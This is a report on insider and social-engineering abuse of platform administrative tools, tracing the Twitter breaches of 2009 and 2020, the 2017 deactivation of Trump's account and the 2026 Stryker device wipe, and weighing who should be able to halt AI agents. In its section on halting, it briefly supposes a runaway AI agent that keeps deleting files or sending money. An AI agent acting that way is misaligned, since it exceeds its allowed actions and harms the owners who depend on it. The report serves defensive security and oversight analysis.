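# Insider and social-engineering abuse of platform administrative tools, and who should be able to halt AI agents

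## What administrative tools can do and why they attract abuse

An administrative tool is an internal program or console that lets authorised staff act on other people's accounts, devices or AI agents. Support workers use these tools to let customers back into their accounts, moderators to suspend accounts that send spam or threats, and company technicians to erase stolen laptops remotely. The owner takes no part and may learn of the action only afterwards. A large service could hardly run without such a tool, but anyone who gets hold of it has power over every account it can reach.

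Much of the need for these tools comes from ordinary mishaps. Users forget their credentials, sell or break the phone that held them, or lose access to the email address behind their account, according to account recovery guidance from IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals. An automatic password reset sends its message to the email address on file, so if the user has lost that address, a staff member has to change it by hand. Twitter's support team had a tool for this by January 2009, according to the company's blog post *Monday Morning Madness* (2009).

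A staff member who changes the address on file for an account can undo every protection the owner has set up. A login normally rests on a password and often on a second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone. Account recovery exists for people who have lost these, so it has to work without them. NIST, the US standards institute, describes one common sequence in its digital identity guidelines, in which the service sends a recovery code to an address on file, the person enters the code, and the person can then attach new login factors to the account. If a staff member has replaced the address, the code goes to whoever controls the new one. That person can set a new password without knowing the old one and, where recovery also covers the second factor, register their own phone without having the owner's.

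The same guidelines require a service to confirm a new recovery address by sending a code to it, and to notify the owner of every recovery. The code proves only that someone can read mail at the new address, and that person could be an intruder. The notice protects the owner better, provided that the tool cannot also change where notices are sent.

### Reading, acting as the user, and stopping the user

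Administrative tools can give staff three kinds of power over a user's account. Staff may be able to read private information, such as direct messages or a phone number. They may also be able to act as the user, by posting in the user's name or setting a password that lets someone else log in. Finally, they may be able to stop the user by suspending, locking or deleting the account. Reading harms the user whose private information is exposed. Acting as the user also harms people who believe the false messages, and stopping the user also harms people who depended on the user's work. These powers can overlap. For example, a password reset that lets someone else log in also locks the owner out.

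Although the main subject here is the power to stop accounts and agents, some of the best-documented cases involve people reading users' data and acting as them. Those cases matter because they show how people gain access to administrative tools. An intruder with an administrator's password can do whatever that password allows, whether that is reading private messages or suspending an account.

Outsiders must first gain access. They guess or steal a credential, or they use social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access or performing an action. From here on, "insider" means an employee, contractor or supplier's worker with legitimate access, or a former one whose access still works. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses a broader definition that includes anyone who has or ever had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or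 knowledge of them. Outsiders and insiders can also work together. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes criminals who recruit an insider to enable fraud or theft.

Abuse by either group is hard to spot because the tool records a valid login by an authorised account. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, an observer can rarely tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Booth would also count AI agents inside a company as insiders. He has a point, since an agent with an administrator's credentials can do what the administrator can, but dismissal and prosecution deter only people, so it is clearer to reserve "insider" for them.

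### The Twitter breaches of 2009

The first well-documented case comes from a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. *In the Matter of Twitter, Inc* (2010) alleged that Twitter had promised its users reasonable security and had not provided it. When the FTC announced the settlement, it noted that a complaint is not a ruling that a company broke the law. Twitter settled without admitting a violation, but it did confirm two intrusions.

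From about July 2006 until July 2009, according to the complaint, Twitter gave almost all of its employees administrative control of the system. They could reset a user's password, read private tweets and messages, and send tweets in a user's name. Twitter had fewer than 50 employees in early 2009, according to its *FTC Announcement* (2010). The arrangement is understandable in a company that small, where anyone may end up answering a support request, but it made nearly every employee's password worth stealing. Until January 2009, employees entered their administrative passwords on the same public web page where ordinary users logged in. Until July 2008, Twitter provided no work email, so employees used personal accounts for company business, and their messages often displayed the personal address.

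The first intruder came in through Twitter's public login page on about January 4, 2009, by guessing the password of a woman on the company's support team. He was an 18-year-old student who went by GMZ, and the journalist Zetter (2009) interviewed him for *Weak Password Brings 'Happiness' to Twitter Hacker*. He had noticed the woman's name among the followers of many accounts and took her for a popular user, not an administrator. He wrote a program that tried English words as her password and left it running overnight. Twitter set no limit on rapid login attempts, and by late Monday morning the program had found the password, "happiness".

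GMZ now had tools that gave access to any account on the service. He reset a number of passwords and posted some of them on a website, where other people picked them up. Tweets then went out from nine accounts, including that of Fox News. One, in the name of President-elect Barack Obama, offered more than 150,000 followers a chance to win $500 in petrol for filling in a survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used 'happiness' to access Twitter accounts* (2009) attributed the false messages to GMZ, whereas the FTC's later complaint attributed them to the people who used the posted passwords. If the FTC is right, one guessed password had enabled other people to tweet from these accounts within hours. Twitter counted 33 compromised accounts that morning and later raised the figure to 45. It took the support tools offline at once, which shut out the intruder but also left its support team without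 them.

According to the FTC's complaint, a different intruder broke into an employee's personal email account around April 27, found two old passwords stored there in plain text, and inferred the administrative password from them. *Twitter Confirms Hacker Gained Access* (Prince, 2009) reports a slightly different version from a French hacker calling himself Hacker Croll, who said he had reset the password of an administrator's Yahoo mailbox by answering its secret question and had found her Twitter password inside. He published 13 screenshots of Twitter's administration panel, with internal data on accounts including those of Britney Spears and Ashton Kutcher.

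Croll called his method social engineering, though strictly speaking he deceived nobody, since an automated recovery page accepted his answer. He exploited account recovery, the same weakness that makes changing an account's email address so powerful. But he started one step earlier, using Yahoo's recovery process to get into the mailbox and then using the mailbox to get into Twitter.

In its first statement on the April intrusion, Twitter (2009) said that the intruder had viewed 10 accounts and had not changed any passwords. The FTC later alleged that the intruder had reset at least one password, and Twitter accepted this in its 2010 announcement. Twitter also reported in that announcement that it had cut off the intruder in under 18 minutes, which was quick but still too late to protect those 10 accounts.

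The FTC listed seven precautions that Twitter had failed to take. Five concerned passwords and the login page. Twitter did not require administrative passwords to be hard to guess and different from those staff used elsewhere, forbid staff to keep them in plain text in personal email accounts, disable them after a reasonable number of failed attempts, or make them expire, for example every 90 days. It also had no separate login page known only to administrators. Twitter lacked other reasonable limits on access too, such as accepting administrative logins only from specified network addresses.

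The remaining item on the list was that Twitter did not restrict each person's access to what their job required. NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* defines this principle as limiting users to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. For administrative tools, this means giving each role only the permissions its work requires and letting it use them on as few targets as possible. The second limit is easy to neglect. GMZ's victim worked in support, so a rule based on jobs alone would probably have left her with access to the tool. It would have reduced the number of passwords worth guessing, but not protected hers. A rule that let her open only the accounts of customers who had asked for help would have kept the intruder out of Obama's account.

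None of the seven items included a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to agree before an action takes effect (also called dual authorisation or multi-party approval). NIST's definition of *dual authorization* adds that each person must be capable of recognising an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A colleague who approves every request without reading it does not meet this condition. In January 2009, an attentive colleague would have had grounds to question a new password for Obama's account, since he had stopped tweeting after the election and had little reason to want one.

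The FTC made its order final in March 2011. Its text, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), defines administrative control broadly, as the ability to access, modify or operate any function of the system through features or credentials meant only for authorised staff. The order barred Twitter for 20 years from misrepresenting how well it protected private information. It also required a written security programme, with a named employee accountable for it. Under that programme Twitter had to:

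- identify foreseeable risks, explicitly including unauthorised administrative control;
- put safeguards in place against those risks and test them regularly;
- choose suppliers able to protect the data, and bind them by contract to do so;
- adjust the programme as tests or changes in the business revealed problems.

An independent professional had to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years for ten years. Twitter paid no monetary damages (Associated Press, 2011), but the FTC said future violations could cost up to $16,000 each.

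The FTC's *Twitter, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public* (2010) described safeguards appropriate to the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The order did not make each of the seven precautions a specific duty, so Twitter still decided how many people should hold the tools and whether anyone should approve their use. Outsiders took over Twitter's administrative tools again in 2020. The government sued under the order in 2022, but over a different matter. Twitter had used phone numbers and email addresses for advertising after users supplied them to secure their accounts. In 2026, other outsiders took over administrative tools at the medical technology company Stryker.

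### Halting an AI agent, and two opposite errors

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with some independence from the person it works for. It might answer customers' messages, reconcile invoices, or write and run programs. It needs credentials and computing resources to do this, and it can keep working unattended. Companies that run many agents therefore want a way to stop one that misbehaves, and agent platforms give administrators that power.

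A halt is any action that stops an agent from working: blocking it, suspending it, stopping its computing resources, revoking its credentials or deleting it. Halt authority is a person's or program's permission to halt agents it does not own. It extends the long-standing power to suspend users, but halting an agent has different consequences. An agent halted midway through a task may leave records half updated. A suspended user usually complains at once, but an agent may stop without anyone being told, so that its owner notices only when the work fails to arrive.

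The authority to halt AI agents can go wrong in two opposite ways. A wrongful halt is one that the platform's own rules did not justify, whether the person who ordered it was malicious or mistaken. In 2017, a worker did the equivalent to a human user by deactivating Donald Trump's Twitter account. A failed halt is a justified halt that did not happen in time, so the agent kept deleting files or sending money, for example.

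Protecting against wrongful halts can make it more likely that a necessary halt comes too late, and vice versa. If every halt needs two people, an angry employee or someone with one stolen password can't halt an agent alone, but a runaway agent keeps running until the second person responds. If any employee can halt any agent alone, someone can nearly always act, but the company has recreated Twitter's arrangement of 2006 to 2009. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, says that two-person control reduces insider risk, but tells organisations to consider the risk it creates when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response.

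Whether it is worse to stop something by mistake or to leave a compromised one running depends on what is being stopped. For login credentials, NIST holds that leaving a compromised credential active usually does more harm than cancelling a sound one by mistake. That is plausible, because the owner can often get back in by another route. Under the same guidelines, a service that suspends a suspect credential should restore it once the owner logs in with another valid one and asks for it back. The ranking also suits an agent that drafts advertisements, since an hour's pause does little harm, but it fits poorly for an agent that monitors hospital alarms, where the interruption may be just what an attacker wants. It fits even less well for deletion, which may leave nothing to restore.

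Not every precaution involves this trade-off. A password that is hard to guess delays an honest administrator by a few seconds. Disabling a password after repeated failures, which the FTC faulted Twitter for not doing, does involve it, because an outsider can, just by guessing wrong, lock out an administrator who is about to halt a dangerous agent.

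## How outsiders took over administrative tools: Twitter in 2020 and Stryker in 2026

In July 2020, outsiders took over Twitter's administrative tools by telephoning employees, eleven years after an intruder had done so by guessing a support worker's password. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies, conducted the fullest public investigation. The hackers had hijacked the Twitter accounts of several companies it oversees. The department published its findings on October 14, 2020, according to *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020), a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

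### Two rounds of phone calls

On the afternoon of July 14, one or more hackers began calling several Twitter employees, claiming to work on the company's IT help desk and offering to fix a problem with the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection staff use to reach internal systems from home. Twitter had moved to remote work in March, and VPN trouble was so common that the offer sounded routine. According to SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials*, the hackers had apparently looked up employees' job titles and basic duties, and they may have learned more during the calls. Hank Schless of the security firm Lookout told SC Media that someone working at home can't walk down the hall to check who is calling.

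The caller then directed the employee to an imitation of the VPN login page, at a web address similar to the real one. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the regulator as saying that the hackers entered the employee's username and password on the real page as the employee typed them into the false one. Twitter's system then sent the employee its usual request to confirm the login with a second factor, and some employees confirmed it. In IT World Canada's version, the employee typed a code into the false page and the hackers copied it into the real one. In both versions, the second factor verified the employee but not the website the employee was using. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware security key, also checks the website, so it will not complete a login that starts on an imitation page.

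Some employees found the calls suspicious and reported them to Twitter's internal fraud monitoring team. If those reports came in on July 14, the team had most of a day to warn everyone who could use the administrative tools. TechTarget notes that the regulator did not say what, if anything, the team did.

At least one employee believed the caller. This first victim had no access to the administrative tools, so the hackers used the employee's account to read internal web pages that explained how to reach other applications. According to CPO Magazine, they also learned which employees could use the tools. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes the same sequence in more general terms. Least privilege had kept the tools out of this victim's reach, but the hackers could still use an ordinary account to find out whom to call next, and that information should have been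 protected too.

On July 15 the hackers made a second round of calls with the same story, this time to employees who did have access. Some worked in the department that answers sensitive legal requests from around the world, such as court orders, and enforces the rules against abusive behaviour. Four employees gave up their credentials, according to Cooley (2020) in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. The hackers went from the first calls to hijacking accounts in roughly 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack*.

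### From short usernames to bitcoin

The hackers used the tools to change the email addresses and login credentials of the accounts they targeted. Twitter confirmed that they reset the passwords of 45 accounts, logged in and tweeted from them. The person who looked after @6, one of the first accounts taken over, had set up two-factor authentication, but it didn't stop the hackers.

At first the hackers wanted the usernames themselves. Collectors pay for short "OG" ("original gangster") names, each a single word, letter or number, which early users of the service had taken. The hackers began discussing sales soon after they gained access to the tools. Just before 2 p.m., they hijacked several OG accounts and used them to tweet screenshots of an internal Twitter tool. One buyer, a British man named Joseph O'Connor, agreed to pay $10,000 for access to a single account, according to the U.S.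 Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

In the afternoon the hackers moved on to verified accounts, whose blue badge meant that Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity. They started with a cryptocurrency trader's account, which they used to send private messages asking for 0.01 bitcoin in return for trading information. They then tweeted about a bitcoin giveaway from the account of the exchange Binance and ten other accounts connected with cryptocurrency, including those of Coinbase, Gemini and Square. Over the following hours they posted from the accounts of Apple, Uber, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Joe Biden and others with millions of followers, promising to send back double whatever bitcoin a reader sent. When some of the messages disappeared, the hackers posted them again.

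Twitter counted 130 accounts that the attackers targeted. They tweeted from 45 of them, and the bitcoin messages drew most of the attention, but they also opened the private message inboxes of up to 36, including that of an elected official in the Netherlands. They downloaded the full account archives of seven. Twitter had first said up to eight, none of them verified.

The hackers took little money, considering that they could post as a presidential candidate. Mrs Justice Hill's 2025 judgment in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors*, at the High Court in London, records 426 transfers on July 15 and 16, totalling just over 12.86 bitcoin. The New York regulator valued the takings at about $118,000, or some $277 per transfer. The sum might have been larger if cryptocurrency exchanges had not quickly blocked payments to the hackers' bitcoin addresses, stopping thousands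 of transactions, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. A handful of customers of Gemini, Square and Coinbase still sent $22,000. PC Gamer's *Teenage 'mastermind' who hacked high-profile Twitter accounts is off to the slammer* reports that the police later seized all of the bitcoin and expected to return it to its owners.

The regulator worried more about what somebody else might have done with the same access. It pointed to cases in which people had used social media to manipulate markets and interfere with elections, and the United States was about to elect a president. The hackers had revealed the breach to millions of readers by posting an obvious scam. An intruder who only wanted to read messages would have had no reason to post anything, and Twitter might have taken much longer to notice the intrusion.

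### How many people could use the tools

The regulator found that over 1,000 Twitter employees had access to the internal tools, for work such as maintaining accounts, reviewing content and answering reports of broken rules. In *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020), two former employees had already said that, earlier in 2020, more than 1,000 employees and contractors could change an account's settings and hand control to someone else.

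The Bloomberg reporters Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner (2020) gave a higher number in *Twitter's Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts*. They wrote that 1,500 workers reset accounts, reviewed breaches and dealt with possible rule violations, and a Twitter spokeswoman confirmed that 1,500 employees and contractors helped oversee user accounts. The two figures can both be correct, since the regulator's describes employees and Bloomberg's includes contractors. Overseeing accounts covered a range of duties, so the spokeswoman's confirmation does not show that all 1,500 could hand control of an account to someone else. She said that Twitter had no sign that its outside partners had played a part in the breach.

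By 2020, Twitter restricted its administrative tools to staff whose jobs required them, but the company had grown so much that at least twenty times as many people had access as in early 2009. Twitter said it granted access only for valid business reasons. That may well be true, because many employees would need the tools to run a service with 186 million daily users.

The more employees have access to an administrative tool, the more people hackers can try to fool by phone, and each extra call takes little effort. If, for illustration, one employee in 50 would believe such a call, hackers who phoned 50 employees would have about a 64% chance of fooling at least one. Giving fewer employees access would reduce the number of targets, and a quick warning after the first suspicious call would make the remaining employees harder to fool.

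The tools also had few limits on which accounts a worker could change. The regulator said someone with access to them could take over any Twitter user's account. Donald Trump's account, which the hackers did not hijack, was one exception. Twitter had added protection to it after a worker deactivated it in 2017.

Former security employees told Robertson and colleagues that Twitter's board had heard concerns about insiders' access to accounts almost every year from 2015 to 2019, but had put other priorities first. Others who knew about the presentations said the problem was not always described as urgent. The company's spokeswoman disputed the former employees' account of its oversight. But Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, told investors after the hack that Twitter "fell behind" in protecting staff against social engineering and in restricting its internal tools. Twitter had also gone seven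 months without a chief information security officer.

### The claim of a paid insider

Observers guessed early on that the hackers had used an administrative account. Steven Bellovin, in his blog post *Hot Take on the Twitter Hack* (2020), written the day of the hack, considered this plausible because the same thing had happened in 2009. It was less clear how the hackers had obtained the account. That same day, several people who said they had taken part told the news site Vice that they had paid insiders at Twitter for access.

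Later evidence suggests that the hackers had no paid accomplice inside Twitter. The regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. Twitter described a campaign of deceptive phone calls, and the Justice Department also attributes the access to social engineering. Some of the employees who received the calls reported them at the time. Hackers who already had a paid accomplice with access to the tools would have had little need to call several employees, break into an account that could not use the tools, and then start calling again.

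None of this rules out a bribe that left no trace, but the claims that there was one are weak evidence. The people who made them may not have known how the ringleader got in, and anyone selling hijacked accounts benefits from telling customers that he has a reliable source inside the company.

A hardware key would have stopped the attack through the fake login page, but a corrupt employee would have had a key to use. Requiring a colleague's approval offers some protection in both cases.

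### Twitter's own mass lockout

Twitter had to stop the messages before it knew which employees' credentials the hackers held. Elon Musk's account posted the scam at about 20:17 UTC. About an hour and a half later Twitter announced that it was dealing with a security incident, and soon afterwards it stopped a large number of accounts, including many verified ones, from tweeting or changing their passwords. It also locked accounts with recently changed passwords. Twitter said it did this to keep the attackers from spreading the scam further or taking over more accounts while it investigated.

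Nearly all of the restricted accounts belonged to people whom the hackers had not touched. Twitter accepted this to avoid missing accounts that the hackers had taken over. That was defensible for a few hours, while the next hijacked account might have belonged to a head of government and Twitter could easily lift the restriction. Twitter let many accounts tweet again late the same day, and by July 18 it had restored most of the accounts it had locked pending a password change.

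Twitter's incident team also secured the internal systems and revoked access to them, which shut out honest employees along with the intruders. Two weeks later, Twitter was still heavily limiting access. It warned users to expect slower responses to support requests and reports of abusive tweets, and it had disabled the feature that lets people download their own data. As in 2009, Twitter could not exclude the intruders without hindering the people who help users recover their accounts.

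Twitter made some lasting changes. According to IT World Canada, it replaced its app-based second factor with physical security keys. It also reduced the number of employees who could use the tools, although this slowed some of their work. In late September it announced a new chief information security officer. SecurityWeek reports that the regulator acknowledged these steps but criticised Twitter for not giving the public real-time updates during the attack.

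New York's cybersecurity regulation covers financial companies and did not apply to Twitter, so the department had used it only as a benchmark for Twitter's weak access controls and monitoring. In April 2020, three months before the calls, the department had warned the firms it regulates about the risks of remote work, according to ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The department now proposed that a new council designate some social media companies as "systemically important", as the United States does with the largest financial institutions, and that an expert agency supervise their security and stress-test them. Sullivan & Cromwell judged that this would probably need new legislation.

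### The prosecutions

Investigators identified the main suspects within about two weeks. On July 31, 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* named two of them. Mason Sheppard, 19, from Bognor Regis, England, faced charges of conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering and of intentionally accessing a protected computer. Nima Fazeli, 22, from Orlando, faced a charge of aiding and abetting such access. Both still faced charges in March 2021.

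The third suspect, Graham Ivan Clark, was 17 at the time. Federal prosecutors referred his case to the state attorney in Tampa, Florida, who treated him as the organiser. Clark pleaded guilty to all the state charges on March 16, 2021, in exchange for three years in a juvenile facility, according to Axios' *Mastermind behind Twitter cryptocurrency hack sentenced to three years* (2021).

O'Connor, who had agreed to pay $10,000 for an account, was sentenced to five years in prison in June 2023 after his extradition from Spain. Besides the Twitter hack, the sentence covered his part in stealing cryptocurrency then worth about $794,000 from a Manhattan company, breaking into TikTok and Snapchat accounts, and stalking and threatening people, one of them a minor.

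In a November 2025 judgment, Hill ordered the recovery of cryptocurrency worth about £4.1 million as the proceeds of unlawful conduct. It was held in accounts that two other men had opened for O'Connor. Investigators had not found its original source, but they had traced much of it back to transactions in February and March 2020, months before the hack, so it would be a mistake to count it as profit from taking over Twitter's tools.

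### The wiping of Stryker's devices

The hackers who broke into Twitter in 2020 wanted to use the accounts they took over, while the people who attacked Stryker in 2026 wanted to stop the company's computers from working.

Stryker makes surgical and neurotechnology equipment and employs more than 53,000 people, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Stryker taken down by Iran-linked wiper attack* (2026). Stryker managed its employees' laptops and phones through Microsoft Intune, a console that lets an administrator control and erase devices remotely.

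On March 11, 2026, attackers used that function on the company itself. Stryker (2026), in a March 16 letter signed by its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, confirmed that the attackers had carried out the wipe through Intune and disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. Employees in the United States, Ireland, Costa Rica and Australia reported losing their devices in the middle of the night. Some had enrolled their own phones to read work email, and they also lost private data. Stryker told staff to remove the management software from their personal devices.

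A group called Handala claimed the attack and described it as retaliation for a February 28 missile strike on an Iranian school. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, considers Handala a front for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, according to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*.

The number of devices the attackers erased is uncertain. MassDevice reports that Handala claimed on Telegram to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and to have forced offices in 79 countries to close. Handala also claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes of data. Cybersecurity Dive wrote of "thousands" of company devices. Neither Stryker's letter nor CISA (2026) gives a number, though CISA confirmed that the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment and warned other organisations about attackers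 who misuse legitimate device-management software.

Handala's figure of 200,000 would amount to nearly four machines per employee. That is conceivable at a manufacturer with many servers, but an attacker who wants to spread alarm has good reason to exaggerate. Mishcon de Reya first attributes the figure to Handala, then repeats it as fact later in the same article. It is safest to say that the attackers erased thousands of devices and that the true total may be much higher.

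Stryker did not explain in its March statements how the attackers gained control of Intune. Unit 42 reports that Handala generally steals credentials through phishing and uses them to enter the console, but this describes the group's other attacks and is not a finding about Stryker. Reports that the attackers also put Handala's logo on the company's login page suggest that they had extensive access to the system that manages employees' identities.

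Two of Stryker's early statements needed correcting. Lobo's letter had said that the attackers deployed no malware, but on March 23 Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) disclosed that investigators had found a malicious file. The attackers had used it to run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread to other machines. The letter had also said that the attack affected only the company's internal Microsoft environment. A later regulatory filing, quoted by Boardroom Alpha, described disruption to the corporate network "including but not limited to" that environment. Neither correction changes the account of the wipe, but the file shows that an attacker who does damage with legitimate commands may still use other software to avoid detection.

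### Three weeks of disruption

The wipe disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Some sites went back to pen and paper, and sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. The company said its products remained safe to use because they did not depend on the systems under attack. But it acknowledged that hospitals had rescheduled some operations planned for the week of March 16 because patient-specific implants would arrive late. In Britain, the National Health Service said the attack had affected certain orders and an interim ordering system was in place.

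Some hospitals also chose to disconnect from LIFENET, a Stryker service that paramedics use to send heart readings ahead to emergency doctors. Stryker said that LIFENET was working normally and that it had verified the flow of data. The hospitals could not easily check this, and they had good reason to distrust a supplier that had just lost control of its own devices. But disconnecting left heart attack patients without a service that speeds up their treatment, even though the intrusion had apparently not reached it.

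Stryker had restored most of its manufacturing by late March. According to MarketBeat, Lobo later told investors that the company was "fully operational across our global manufacturing network" as of the week of April 1, about three weeks after the attack. The attack had a material effect on first-quarter earnings, and *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* (Newmarker, 2026) reports that results fell short of analysts' expectations. The chief financial officer said the effect on sales looked larger because the attack came late in the quarter, delaying shipments and the recording of revenue.

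Twitter locked users out by changing a setting that it could change back, so most of them could tweet again within hours or days. Erasing a device, by contrast, destroys its data, so somebody has to rebuild the machine and restore the data from a backup. Unit 42 advises companies to keep backups offline, where an intruder who controls the management console cannot reach them.

### CISA's three recommendations

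CISA issued its alert on March 18, one week after the attack, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. It urged organisations to adopt practices that Microsoft had published a few days earlier, and said that the same principles apply to other companies' device-management software. CISA made three recommendations:

- Give each administrative role only the permissions it needs for daily work, limiting both the actions it can take and the users and devices it can act on.
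- Require phishing-resistant authentication, and use access controls and warning signals to block unauthorised people from privileged actions.
- Require a second administrative account to approve sensitive or high-impact changes, such as wiping a device.

Each of these measures would have acted at a different point in the attack. If each Stryker administrator had been able to manage only one country's devices, an intruder with one administrator's account could have erased only those. Phishing-resistant authentication would have helped if the attackers got in by phishing, which Stryker has not confirmed. An approval requirement works however attackers get in, because it applies when someone gives the command. Mishcon de Reya argues that this requirement would have significantly limited the attackers' ability to issue mass wipes in a single action.

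CISA's third recommendation covers changes to scripts, configurations and administrative roles as well as the wipe command. Otherwise, an intruder who could not wipe devices directly might write a script that does the same damage, or give a second account he controls the power to approve his requests.

American Banker points out that guidance from the body that coordinates US banking regulators already called for more than one privileged user to approve certain administrative changes, and for stronger authentication for users with high-risk access. Stryker is not a bank, but anyone running a console that could erase a company's computers could have followed the same advice.

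### Fake help desks in October 2026

Security keys do not end the threat from callers who pose as the help desk. On October 30, 2026, Microsoft described two intrusions in which the attackers never needed an employee to enter a password on a fake page. The Hacker News' *Attackers Pose as IT Support on Microsoft Teams* (2026) gives the details.

The attackers messaged and called employees on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, using names that suggested they worked in the employees' own IT support. They persuaded each employee to open a remote-help program built into Windows and read out its connection code, which gave the attackers control of the computer. A hardware key would probably have helped little at this stage, because the employee had already logged in.

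The attackers then went after digital certificates, which people and computers can present when they log in. Many companies run a service that issues these certificates, and the affected companies had configured theirs insecurely. In one intrusion, an ordinary user could request a certificate in another account's name, including an administrator's. The attackers requested certificates in the names of privileged accounts, and the service issued them.

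Resetting an administrator's password did not cancel such a certificate, which is a separate credential. A system that accepts the certificate checks whether the company's certificate service issued it and which account it names, not the password. Erasing the first computer doesn't help either if the attackers have copied the certificate elsewhere. Defenders have to revoke the certificate itself and correct the settings that allowed it, or the attackers can obtain another. Likewise, anyone who halts a person or an agent by revoking credentials must know every credential the account can use.

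In one of the two intrusions, Microsoft's security software responded automatically. The attackers targeted three users in the first wave of calls and obtained certificates for three highly privileged accounts. The software disabled those identities and ended their sessions, but its automatic response did not cover one privileged account. About 90 minutes later, the attackers targeted 16 more users and obtained certificates for eight more privileged accounts. The software then blocked more than 1,000 attempts to log in or reach files. It also interrupted the attackers after they had begun copying password data from a domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network.

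The attackers kept using the account that was exempt from the automatic response. They used it to reach a file server and copy company data to an outside server. Neither the amount of data nor the reason for the exemption is public. A company might exempt an account because an important service would fail if the software disabled the account by mistake. That is reasonable, but it means that nothing will automatically stop the misuse of the company's most important accounts. Those accounts need another safeguard, such as a person on duty who can disable them.

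### Valid credentials and no second person

At Twitter, the hackers logged in with employees' real passwords and a second factor that the employees had approved. In the cases Microsoft described, the companies' own services had issued the certificates. Stryker has not said whose credentials the attackers used, but the commands went through the console its administrators used every day, and the devices carried them out. Stricter credential checks would have kept some of these intruders out, but once they were in, a system that checked only whether the account had permission would have accepted their commands.

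Nothing in the published reports suggests that any of these systems required a second person's approval. An attacker with one employee's account could change the email address on Joe Biden's account, and an ordinary user could obtain an administrator's certificate by requesting one. If a colleague had been asked to approve new email addresses for Apple, Uber and a presidential candidate on the same afternoon, or the erasure of thousands of working laptops, they would have had good reason to call and check first.

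CISA's wording, however, calls for approval from a second administrative *account*, and stealing an account is easier than persuading its owner to approve a harmful change. Twitter's hackers tricked four employees into giving up their credentials in about a day. If two of those employees could have approved each other's changes, the hackers could have requested a change from one account and approved it from the other.

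## Abuse by people who already had access

The hackers who took over Twitter's administrative tools in 2020 spent about a day on phone calls before they could use them. Insiders can skip that step. They log in with their own passwords and security keys, and the tools accept their commands because issuing those commands is their job. Some insiders abuse their access as they leave a job. The person behind the most famous wrongful halt of a user account did it on his last day. Others take bribes, work for a government, or have enough authority over a system to get around its checks.

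### The deactivation of Donald Trump's account in 2017

Shortly before 7 p.m. on November 2, 2017, President Trump's Twitter account disappeared. Twitter restored it after 11 minutes. The company first said that an employee had deactivated the account through human error. It later said that a customer support employee had done it on their last day at work. As KQED (2017) noted, the company did not mention an error or accident in its second statement.

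Almost four weeks later, a German man in his twenties, Bahtiyar Duysak, told the news site TechCrunch that he was responsible. According to WHYY's *Man who deactivated Trump's Twitter account* (2017), he had been a contractor supplied to Twitter by Pro Unlimited and had worked in the Trust and Safety division, which handles users' reports of abuse and broken rules. Near the end of his final shift, he received a report against Trump's account. He started deactivating it, closed his computer and left the building. He called the result a mistake and said he had never expected the account to go down. He also maintained that he had done only what he was authorised to do.

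Duysak's account is not entirely consistent. In Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump's Account* (2017), a Reuters report, he comes across as having decided to take an unexpected chance. But Kan (2017), in *The Guy Who Shut Down Trump's Twitter Account*, quotes him as saying he did nothing on purpose, and his apology began "If I was involved in this". Twitter would not confirm that he was the worker, although BuzzFeed News also named him, citing two anonymous sources.

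Nobody has explained the timing either. TechCrunch reported that the account went offline hours after Duysak acted. A source quoted by Davis (2017), in *Trump Account Deactivation Raises Twitter Security Questions*, said that anyone with access to the tool could deactivate an account with a click. If the click took effect at once, the account should have gone offline while he was still at his desk. Perhaps the request waited in a queue, or a colleague or a program had to complete it. The choice of remedy depends on which of these happened. If the request waited in a queue, someone at Twitter had hours to notice and cancel it, but cutting off Duysak's access when he left would not have stopped it. If a colleague completed it, a second person was already involved and let it through.

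He claimed to have been authorised. Twitter had evidently permitted him to deactivate accounts that broke its rules, but this does not mean that Trump's account had broken them. Users had reported it many times, according to DW's *German behind short-lived closure of @realDonaldTrump* (2017), and Twitter had left it up. The company also restored the account within minutes and promised to prevent a repeat, so it clearly considered the deactivation wrongful. Requiring a second person to approve the deactivation of a prominent account would probably have prevented this, provided that person checked whose account it was.

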